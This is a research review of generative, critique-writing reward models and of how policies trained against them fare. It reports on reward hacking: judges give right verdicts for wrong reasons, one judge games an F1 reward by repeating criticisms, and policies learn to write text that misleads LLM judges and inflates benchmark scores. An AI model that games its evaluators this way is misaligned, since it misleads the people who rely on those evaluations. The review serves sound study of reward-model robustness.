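CLoud and Critic-RM use an extra output layer to turn a critique into a number. Generative reward models omit this layer. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues asked a language model whether a solution was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In a second version, the model wrote out its reasoning first, and they averaged the probability over several attempts. In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Mahan, Van Phung and colleagues had a model compare two responses in writing and then choose one. They trained it on the samples of its own reasoning that led to the choice people had made.

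Developers then began training the reward model itself with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-GRM and J1, two examples from 2025, were both trained with GRPO.

DeepSeek-GRM samples several judgements of the same responses. Each judgement contains criteria devised for the prompt, a critique, and a score out of ten for every response. A judgement earns a reward of 1 if it gives the highest score to the response people preferred, and −1 if not. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the 27-billion-parameter version at 88.5% on RewardBench, two points below the best Critic-RM model, which is more than twice the size.

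J1 samples written reasoning that ends in a choice between two responses. The reward depends on choosing correctly, including when the responses appear in the opposite order. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter J1 scores 85.7% on RewardBench, while EvalPlanner, an earlier judge of the same size that learned from fixed pairs of good and bad reasoning, scores 83.0%. The gap is wider on JudgeBench, a set of difficult reasoning and knowledge questions, where J1 scores 42.0% and EvalPlanner 30.2%. JudgeBench counts a verdict only if it is right in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

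PPO needs a score for each response, and DeepSeek-GRM supplies one directly. A judge that only chooses between two responses needs an extra step to produce one, such as a tournament among the policy's responses.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Neither reward depends on whether the critique is true. This matters less in mathematics, because few wrong derivations end in the right number. But a judge that guesses between two responses will be right half the time.

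Suppose response A is correct and response B cites an invented study. The table shows four sampled judgements under three reward rules. The number in brackets is the advantage GRPO would compute from the group's rewards.

| Reason given | Verdict | Reward for verdict only | Bonus of 0.5 for a sound reason | Reward only if both are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's study does not exist | A | 1 (+0.58) | 1.5 (+1.15) | 1 (+1.73) |
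| A is easier to read | A | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+0.23) | 0 (−0.58) |
| A is shorter | A | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+0.23) | 0 (−0.58) |
| B backs its claim with a study | B | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1.61) | 0 (−0.58) |

If the reward depends only on the verdict, training reinforces "A is shorter" as strongly as the discovery that the study is invented. A bonus for the sound reason reinforces it more than the other two, but still reinforces them. Only the strictest rule discourages them, and it penalises a correct verdict with a bad reason as much as a wrong verdict. If all four judgements had chosen A, the verdict-only rule would have given them equal rewards and therefore zero advantages, so the judge would have learned nothing from the group.

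*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique, using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences. A critique counted as flawed if its main points overlapped too little with the annotators'. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge trained with reinforcement learning. On maths problems, a right answer with invalid working was extremely rare.

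These rates depend heavily on how strictly one compares the reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of only 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair, then checked whether each judge had identified the deciding factors. It worked from the annotators' comments for HelpSteer3, but saw only the correct label for two other test sets, so a "sound" reason there means one that agrees with Gemini 3 Pro's own explanation.

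Lai and colleagues found that some judges give unsound reasons for their correct verdicts more often than guessing would explain. If a judge either finds the true reason or flips a coin, and is right with probability a, then a share (1 − a)/a of its correct verdicts are lucky. RRM-32B, an open judge trained with reinforcement learning, is 74.7% accurate on HelpSteer3, so guessing would account for 34% of its correct verdicts. The measured share with unsound reasons was 59%. A likely explanation is that RRM-32B relies on features such as formatting, which predict the better answer more often than chance but aren't what makes it better.

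A policy can exploit such features. Lai and colleagues trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning, one on verdicts from RRM-32B and the other on verdicts from Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model used as a judge. The two judges' accuracies differed by less than a point on each of the three test sets, but only 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had unsound reasons. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained on Qwen3-14B's verdicts kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained on RRM-32B's collapsed.

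Lai and colleagues report that the share of verdicts with both the right choice and a sound reason correlates at 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policy, depending on the test set. Accuracy alone correlates at only 0.22 to 0.38. But the collapsed RRM-32B run accounts for much of this difference. The published scores of the other six judges give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. The stricter measure still predicts policy quality better, but with only six judges the advantage is uncertain.

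A judge may also reach its verdict for reasons other than the one it states. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained language models both to detect whether a summary had a flaw and to describe the flaw. The gap between detection and description showed no clear sign of closing as the models got larger, which suggests that they had information about flaws that they did not put into words. A judge that writes a poor critique might therefore still have good grounds for its verdict, and training it to write a better critique might not change the verdict.

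### Rewarding agreement with human reasons

RM-NLHF, the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues, uses the bonus rule from the table. The judge's reward is −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict, and 1 for a right verdict, or 1 + λ if the critique also overlaps enough with the annotator's. A separate language model extracts the main points of both critiques and computes F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's points that the annotator also made) with recall (the share of the annotator's points that the judge also made). The bonus requires an F1 above 0.5. If the annotator made two points and the judge makes three, one match gives an F1 of 0.4, which is too low for the bonus, and two matches give 0.8, which is high enough.

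The researchers first rewarded recall alone, and the judge learned to write as many criticisms as possible. F1 discourages this because unmatched criticisms lower precision. In long runs, however, the judge exploited F1 by repeating the same criticism many times, so they instructed the comparing model to check for repetition.

Few preference datasets include human critiques, so RM-NLHF trains a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two responses and the judge's critique. At each step, MetaRM trains on the pairs with human critiques, then supplies the bonus for the rest. A frozen MetaRM became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed, just as a fixed reward model can lose accuracy as the policy changes. Giving the bonus only on annotated pairs was worse than giving no bonus, which Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute to inconsistent rewards.

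Their 7-billion-parameter judge averages 63.4% over seven test sets, compared with 61.6% for a version trained without the critique bonus. (The paper prints the first average as 64.8%, which does not match its seven scores.) They then used each judge to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with 100 steps of GRPO. Four language models compared the two policies' answers on Arena-Hard v2 and, on average, preferred the RM-NLHF policy's answer in 52% of cases and the other policy's in 39%. The RM-NLHF policy's responses were also shorter, so length does not explain the preference.

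*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and another language model matches them one to one with a human annotator's. The reward is a score for how many of the annotator's reasons the list contains and how near the top they are, multiplied by 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct verdict with no matching reasons therefore gets no reward. Rewarding the reasons alone did not work, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

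Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, the share of human reasons that the judge recovered fell from 25% to 21%, while the combined reward raised it to 37%. Verdict-only training also raised the share of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other, from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, such reasons almost disappeared.

Lai and colleagues saw a similar decline in their larger judge. They used PPO to train judges of 8 and 14 billion parameters, first rewarding only the verdict and then also requiring a sound reason. Verdict-only training raised the larger judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts that had unsound reasons from 40% to 47%. The stricter reward lowered that share to 29% and raised accuracy to 76.3%. For the smaller judge, verdict-only training hardly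 changed the share.

Policies trained on the verdicts of strictly trained judges had higher average scores than those trained with verdict-only judges, across eight tests of maths, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. The averages were 59.7 and 57.6 with the smaller judges, and 61.7 and 59.4 with the larger ones. Using the smaller judge before it had any training gave a policy that averaged 58.1, slightly better than using it after training on verdicts alone.

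### Rewarding agreement among critiques

Human critiques are expensive, and Liang and colleagues tried to do without human labels. Their method, ConsistRM, samples eight judgements of a pair and averages the verdicts, counting each as +1 or −1. It then adds the average of the labels it gave the pair in earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. Judgements that agree with the label receive a reward of 1, and the others receive −1. If the sum is zero, all receive 0. Critiques that support the label receive a further 0.1 if a text-embedding model places them among the most similar to the other critiques.

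On Qwen3-8B, ConsistRM raised average accuracy over five test sets from 70.9% to 73.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with labels reached 72.5%, and using a simple majority vote as the label reached 71.7%. The bonus for similar critiques accounts for 1.3 points of ConsistRM's gain. On Qwen3-4B, the bonus added 0.7 points on average but lowered accuracy by about a point on two of the five test sets.

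Judgements can agree and still be wrong, and carrying earlier labels forward can preserve an error. Suppose the untrained judge preferred the response with the invented study, so the stored label is −1. In the next round, seven of the eight judgements are correct. Their average is +0.75, which brings the sum to −0.25, so the label stays wrong. Training then penalises the seven correct judgements and rewards the mistaken one. Even eight correct judgements would bring the sum only to zero. If the critiques that praise the study also resemble one another, they earn the bonus too.

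Liang and colleagues recognise that majority voting can produce a false consensus when the samples are highly correlated, and introduce the memory to stabilise the labels. The memory probably helps on average because the starting model is right more often than not. The gains in accuracy show that rewarding consistency can improve the verdicts of a judge that is already fairly good, but not that its reasons become more accurate.

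### Turning human critiques into checklists

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the content of a human critique than a single number. Their method trains a model to write a checklist of the points that a good critique of a given pair should make, and a second model to mark each point as matched, missing or misstated. If m points match, u are missing and e are misstated, the critique's score is

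2m/(2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three of five checklist points, misses one and misstates one scores 0.67. If it missed the last point instead of misstating it, it would score 0.75, so a misstatement lowers the score more than an omission. However, the formula covers only points on the checklist, so a flaw the judge invents outside it does not lower the score.

Correct verdicts receive a bonus proportional to this score. When every sampled judgement of a pair reaches the wrong verdict, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. EnGRICH then shows the judge one of its failed critiques with the marked checklist, but not the correct verdict, and prompts it to try again. If the new verdict is correct, the new judgement replaces the failed one in the group.

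Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had human critiques. On the rest, the checklist writer gets a higher reward when its checklists score critiques with correct verdicts above those with incorrect ones. The standard for a good critique therefore starts from human reasons but adapts to verdict labels on 80% of the data.

The table compares EnGRICH with other ways of training the same judges. Accuracy is the average over seven test sets. The last three columns give scores for 4-billion-parameter policies after 100 steps of GRPO with the Gemma judges. IFEval uses rules to check whether responses follow instructions such as word limits. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length, and the Arena-Hard v2 scores cover only creative writing.

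| Training of the judge | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, Gemma3-12B | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (for the policy columns, the untrained policy) | 62.9 | 63.1 | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Agreement with human reasons, annotated pairs only | 65.9 | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
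| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

EnGRICH beats verdict-only training by about three points with both judges, and its policy is the best on every test. The IFEval result is particularly useful because no language model does the scoring. On that test, EnGRICH's policy leads the verdict-only policy by 18 of the 541 prompts, which is suggestive for a single comparison but not conclusive.

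In this repeat, RM-NLHF does no better than rewarding verdicts alone, with a gain of 0.3 points on one judge and a loss of 0.2 on the other. This conflicts with the results of Wang, Wang and colleagues, but they used different starting models and 164,000 training pairs, and researchers have less incentive to tune a rival method than their own. Still, the repeat is a reason to doubt that RM-NLHF's bonus works as reliably as its own paper suggests. Nobody has yet tested EnGRICH in the same way.

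### Better reasons on unfamiliar responses

If sound reasons make verdicts more reliable, the benefit should be largest on responses unlike the training pairs, where superficial features may no longer correlate with quality. The results mostly support this. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained their judges with supervision from HelpSteer3 and tested them on other datasets. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, adding the reward for reasons raised accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% on JudgeBench, and from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can ignore style. A 30-billion-parameter judge gained 6.3 and 2.2 points respectively on the same benchmarks.

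The reasons transferred less well. On creative writing, where different annotators had explained their preferences, the judge recovered 25% of the human reasons, compared with 24% before training and 17% after verdict-only training. The extra reward seems to have prevented a decline more than it taught the judge to find new reasons. Even so, the policy trained with this judge scored 69% on the creative-writing prompts in Arena-Hard v2, compared with 62% for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge. On the benchmark's other difficult prompts, the scores were 21% and 19%, with overlapping error margins.

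In the RM-NLHF study, the critique bonus added 2.6 points on HelpSteer3, the source of the human critiques, and an average of 1.7 on the other six test sets. The policy results are a more direct test than any fixed test set.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of EnGRICH one at a time, which shows whether verdicts improve when critiques do. GPT-5.5 compared the judge's critiques with human critiques to find the share of correct verdicts that had an unreliable critique.

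| Version of EnGRICH (Gemma3-12B) | Average accuracy | Right verdicts with an unreliable critique |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No second attempts | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| No reward for the critique | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| Critique supervision on annotated pairs only | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Checklist writer frozen after its initial training | 66.7% | 23.0% |

Better critiques did not always bring better verdicts. The complete version has the best of both, but the version with the worst critiques gives more accurate verdicts than two versions with better critiques. The judge was also slightly less accurate when trained with a frozen checklist writer than when trained on verdicts alone. This suggests that a poor standard for critiques can do more harm than having no standard, as inconsistent rewards did in RM-NLHF.

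### Helping people find the flaws

Critiques can also improve the human labels used to train reward models. A labeller who reads in a critique that a cited study is invented can rate the response lower, and even a scalar reward model trained on that label may learn to do the same. Writing the critiques then adds work to data collection but doesn't slow PPO.

Saunders and colleagues tested this on summaries of stories and articles. Labellers who read a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, whose flaws were harder to spot.

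In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each one, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used PPO to train CriticGPT to score higher on it. Because the contractors knew the bug in advance, they could more easily tell a critique that found it from one that merely sounded thorough. Contractors agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and training on that code produced worse critics.

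On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The human critics had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labellers had rated flawless, and most of that data was not code.

Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues control this balance when CriticGPT writes its critique. They sample 28 critiques and choose the one with the highest value of

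reward-model score + w × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 1.4 and criticises five. If each criticised passage adds w to the score, the first critique ranks higher at w = 0.1 (2.2 to 1.9) and the second ranks higher at w = 0.3 (2.9 to 2.6). A higher w suits a labeller who can check each claim, and a lower one suits a labeller who might believe a false alarm.

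Contractors working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. But if a contractor accepts an invented bug, sound code gets a lower rating, and a reward model trained on that rating learns to penalise such code.

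## Do policies trained against critique-writing reward models turn out better?

The studies that rewarded sound reasons compared only judges that wrote critiques, so they do not show whether such judges train better policies than answer-only judges, which give a score or verdict without written reasoning. Two experiments from 2026 made that comparison and got conflicting results. In one, policies trained with reasoning judges got much higher gold scores than policies trained with answer-only judges. In the other, answer-only judges usually produced the better policy, even though reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs.

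Neither experiment used PPO, and neither result shows that people would prefer the winning policies. The most successful policies trained with reasoning judges had learned to mislead the gold evaluator, and a second judge did not confirm the advantage of the answer-only judges.

### Judges that copy the gold evaluator's reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold evaluator. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used these scores to train judges built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning as well as its scores, a step called distillation, and then trained with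 GRPO on the reward

1 − (predicted score − gold score)²/81

A judge that predicts 6 when the gold score is 8 receives a reward of 0.95. The GRPO stage mostly taught the judges to finish their answers properly. Malformed outputs fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

Liu and colleagues then used GRPO without a KL penalty to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold evaluator scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts. Hosting a reasoning judge took as many GPUs as training the policy.

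Every policy trained with an answer-only judge eventually over-optimised against it. Most reached the judge's maximum score of 9 while their gold scores fell. Larger answer-only judges delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall, and neither did KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.1. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. With the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, gold scores still fell, but they had a higher peak and a milder decline than with its answer-only counterpart.

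The next table compares the larger judges. Agreement with the gold evaluator is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Low |
| Answer-only, 14B, with scoring guidelines for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, distillation then GRPO | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, distillation then GRPO | 89.3 | High |
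| Reasoning, 4B, GRPO only | 85.1 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8B, GRPO only | 86.0 | Low |

The judges that worked did not always agree with the gold evaluator more than those that failed. The distilled 4B judge worked, but it agreed with the gold evaluator less than either 14B judge did and no more than the 8B judge trained with GRPO alone, all of which failed. The judges that worked had all learned from the gold evaluator's reasoning. Giving the 14B judge guidelines that the gold evaluator wrote for each prompt raised its agreement but did not make it work.

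Longer reasoning by the judge also led to better policies. Liu and colleagues distilled three versions of the 8B judge from gold reasoning of different lengths. The judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and their agreement with the gold evaluator was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Policies trained with the 43-token judge over-optimised most severely, and those trained with the 200-token judge generally scored below those trained with the 982-token judge. An ordinary Qwen3-4B reasoning judge that was not trained on gold scores improved the policies only slightly.

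Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in 8-billion-parameter judges that choose between two responses. After training, the reasoning judge matched the gold evaluator's choice on 94.8% of test pairs, and the answer-only judge did so on 90.0%. Each response's reward was the share of the other responses in its GRPO group that it beat. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, and training took about six times as long as with single scores.

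### What the highest-scoring policies had learned

Because gold scores had risen suddenly, Liu and colleagues read about 100 responses from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The policy had stopped doing what users asked and instead consistently wrote text that misleads language-model judges into giving high scores.

The gold evaluator's instructions already included a warning about responses crafted to win a high score. Liu and colleagues revised the instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the gold evaluator still did not detect it.

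The behaviour also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, prompts and format. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. A Llama policy trained with the 8B pairwise judge used similar tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's other difficult prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

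The gold evaluator was therefore over-optimised too, although no policy trained on its scores directly. This is probably because the distilled judges learned its weaknesses along with its reasoning, so they overrated the same responses. Answer-only judges and judges trained with GRPO alone would have had more weaknesses that the gold evaluator did not share.

Liu and colleagues interpret the distillation result more favourably, concluding that supervising a judge's reasoning can be critical where supervising its final scores is not enough. The two explanations may both be partly right, since a judge can copy good reasoning along with its flaws. Some of the slow improvement before the sudden rise may have been real, but the high final scores are not evidence of better answers.

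### The reversal in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a similar comparison on short stories and got the opposite result. They took pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better. Their gold evaluator, a Qwen3-32B model fine-tuned to name the better story immediately, agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They used its labels on about 21,800 more pairs to train Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

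The answer-only judges learned the verdicts by supervised fine-tuning. The gold evaluator outputs no reasoning to imitate, so the reasoning judges trained with GRPO, using a reward for correct verdicts. This raised the 4B judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. Training it to imitate the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B raised accuracy only to 64.7%.

The GRPO reward also included a bonus for judging a pair correctly in both orders, but it had practically no effect. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct verdict in a group, and GRPO cancels that doubling when it divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give the same advantages as rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0.

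At every size, the reasoning judge was more accurate on the fixed pairs. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges in online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the trainer discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, they saved stories from the policy, and the gold evaluator's comparisons of these stories gave each snapshot an Elo rating. A lead of D points corresponds to a predicted win rate of

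1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

The table shows by how much the best snapshot trained with an answer-only judge beat the best one trained with a reasoning judge of the same size. The last column converts this lead into a win rate.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead | 95% interval | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
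| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

Answer-only judges gave the higher peak in seven of the eight settings. Their lead averaged 126 points across all eight, and five of the intervals exclude zero. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the gold evaluator's stored comparisons. Each setting has one training run per type of judge, so repeating the runs with a different random seed could change some of the leads.

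Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end of the run, compared with 60 for the other policies. One run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge shows clear over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose by 163 points, while the policy's gold rating fell by 301. A 301-point drop means the gold evaluator would prefer the step-320 policy's stories to the step-460 policy's about 85% of the time.

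Static accuracy can mislead here because some wrong verdicts do more damage than others. For a given pair of stories, let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the better story relative to the worse one. The DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ) with the right label and −log σ(−βΔ) with the wrong one. The gradients of these two losses differ by

β∇Δ

where ∇Δ is the direction in the policy's parameters that increases Δ fastest. Both the size and the direction of this difference depend on the pair, so two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions. The judges also influence which pairs survive, because the trainer drops those with conflicting verdicts.

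As a second explanation, Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that GRPO, by rewarding the judges only for their verdicts, taught them reasoning that supports the labels on human-written stories but becomes unreliable on the policy's own stories. This is consistent with the previous section, where verdict-only training made some judges' reasons worse. Their experiment did not measure whether these judges' reasoning got worse.

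### Judge checkpoints and sizes

Raychev and colleagues also trained policies against checkpoints of the 4B reasoning judge from several points in its training. The judge's accuracy on the fixed pairs rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but training against the 250-step checkpoint produced a better policy than training against the 300-step one.

A developer who chose the judge checkpoint by accuracy alone would have missed the better one. But this is a single comparison, and the ratings are noisy. In a related run with an untrained reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating jumped from 414 to 542 in ten steps. The result supports trying more than one judge checkpoint in short policy runs, but not assuming that judges get worse after a certain amount of training.

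Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Each rating here is the average of a run's five best snapshots. A 4B policy trained with answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters reached ratings of 1467, 1513 and 1630. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, where the policy reached 1488 with the 8B judge but only 1437 with the 14B judge.

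A linear fit to the logarithms of the model sizes explains 95% of the variation across all 16 runs. In this fit, doubling the judge's size is associated with a gain of 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Doubling the policy's size is associated with a gain of 176 points with answer-only judges and 119 with reasoning judges. The fit has six coefficients for 16 runs, so it summarises these results better than it would predict new ones.

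Larger policies peaked higher with either type of judge, but with reasoning judges they also declined sooner. With the 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked at about step 130, the 4B policy at about step 320, and the two smallest policies near the end of the run. Gao and colleagues had found that larger policies did not exploit a scalar reward model any faster, though they measured speed in KL divergence rather than training steps.

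The best way to divide a fixed number of parameters between policy and judge also depended on the type of judge. With answer-only judges, an 8B policy and a 4B judge reached 1645, compared with 1513 for a 4B policy and an 8B judge. With reasoning judges, the 4B policy and 8B judge did better, at 1488 compared with 1402. That setup takes more compute than its parameter count suggests, because a reasoning judge also writes far more text.

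In a separate set of DPO runs with an answer-only judge, weakening the pull towards the reference policy by reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from under 400 to over 1,100. A strong pull did more harm than good within the length of these runs.

### A different judge of the same stories

Raychev and colleagues list several reasons for caution about the answer-only judges' advantage. The answer-only judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges with GRPO, so the two groups differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The measured advantage also depends on the gold evaluator, which is itself an answer-only model from the Qwen3 family, like the judges that won. The evaluator learned from votes on human-written stories, so its 79% agreement with voters does not establish that it can judge the stories of a heavily trained policy.

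Another model, Qwen3-235B, also compared 80 pairs of stories from the best snapshots of the 4B policy. It chose the story from the policy trained with the answer-only judge in 42 pairs (52.5%, with an interval of 42% to 63%). The answer-only policy won 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion.

Raychev and colleagues call this check inconclusive, but it does suggest that the gold evaluator's ratings exaggerate the advantage. Leads of 135 and 269 points predict about 60 wins in 80, well above the upper end of the interval. Some shrinkage is expected, because the gold evaluator chose the snapshots and the second judge worked from different instructions. The second judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it is not a very independent check.

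Another reason to doubt the ratings is that the gold evaluator compares stories one pair at a time, so it cannot penalise a policy for repeating itself across prompts. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the best answer-only policy's stories began with the same line.

### An answer key as the gold evaluator

Mathematics doesn't require a model as gold evaluator, because a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The reward came from judge models that were given each problem and solution but not the correct answer. It was based on the probabilities they assigned to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether the final answer was right. The judges had no training for the task and wrote no reasoning.

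The experiment therefore cannot compare reasoning judges with answer-only ones. It tests whether the judge's ability or the gap in ability between judge and policy matters more. Kenton and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had argued that policies exploit a judge more when the judge is weaker than the policy.

Wang measured a judge's ability by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. To measure exploitation, Wang set a threshold for each judge at which it initially accepted 80% of correct answers, and tracked the share of wrong answers above it. The fooled fraction is

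(share now − share at the start)/(1 − share at the start)

The table gives the results for the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy on held-out problems. With the 7B Qwen judge, the share of wrong answers above the threshold rose from 16% to 47%, a fooled fraction of 0.37.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Answers the judge accepts, start and step 150 | Policy accuracy at step 150 | Fooled fraction |
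|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68%, 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57%, 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47%, 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60%, 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60%, 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62%, 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59%, 94% | 21% | 0.85 |

No judge clearly improved the policy's accuracy, and most reduced it. Across the 12 combinations of judge and policy, the fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC (interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the ability gap, though the latter's interval includes zero. AUC still leaves much of the variation in the fooled fraction unexplained. The 3B Qwen judge and the 8B Llama judge started with almost the same AUC, but the policy fooled the Qwen judge more.

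Wang defined the gap as logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)). In two comparisons, the judge with the larger gap did not last longer. In the first, the fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps for the 3B Qwen judge paired with the smaller policy (a gap of 2.40) and after about 90 steps for the 7B Qwen judge paired with the larger policy (a gap of 1.49). The second comparison gave the same ordering.

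In these results, the judge's own ability looks like the better guide, but with 12 combinations, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. In 11 of the combinations, the judge was at least as large as the policy, whereas Kenton and colleagues were concerned with weaker judges. The exception was a 0.6B Qwen3 judge for the 1.5B policy. It showed no sign of a gap effect, but it solved the problems about as well as the policy did and came from a different model family.

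Wang also trained both policies with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so its failure to improve with the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so it might not have improved much with any reward in such a short run.

A developer could mistake rising training accuracy for learning when the policy has mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favoured. For the larger policy and the 3B Qwen judge, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in the first 50 steps, but the accuracy of the policy's most likely answers barely changed. This also happened with the answer key as the reward, so it isn't a sign of exploitation.

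The 7B judge accepted one wrong solution that was correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A judge that wrote out its working could redo that sum. If writing out its working raised the judge's AUC, Wang's results suggest that policies would exploit it less. But Wang also cites Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that policies still exploited math verifiers that were more accurate, especially fine-tuned ones. The link between AUC and exploitation may therefore hold only for judges with no special training.

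### Does a gold evaluator favour judges like itself?

The table compares the general-instruction study by Liu and colleagues with the story-writing study by Raychev and colleagues and Wang's study of school maths.

| | General instructions | Creative writing | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | GRPO, no KL penalty | Online DPO, mostly at β = 0.02 | GRPO, no KL penalty |
| Training of answer-only judges | Gold scores | Gold verdicts | None |
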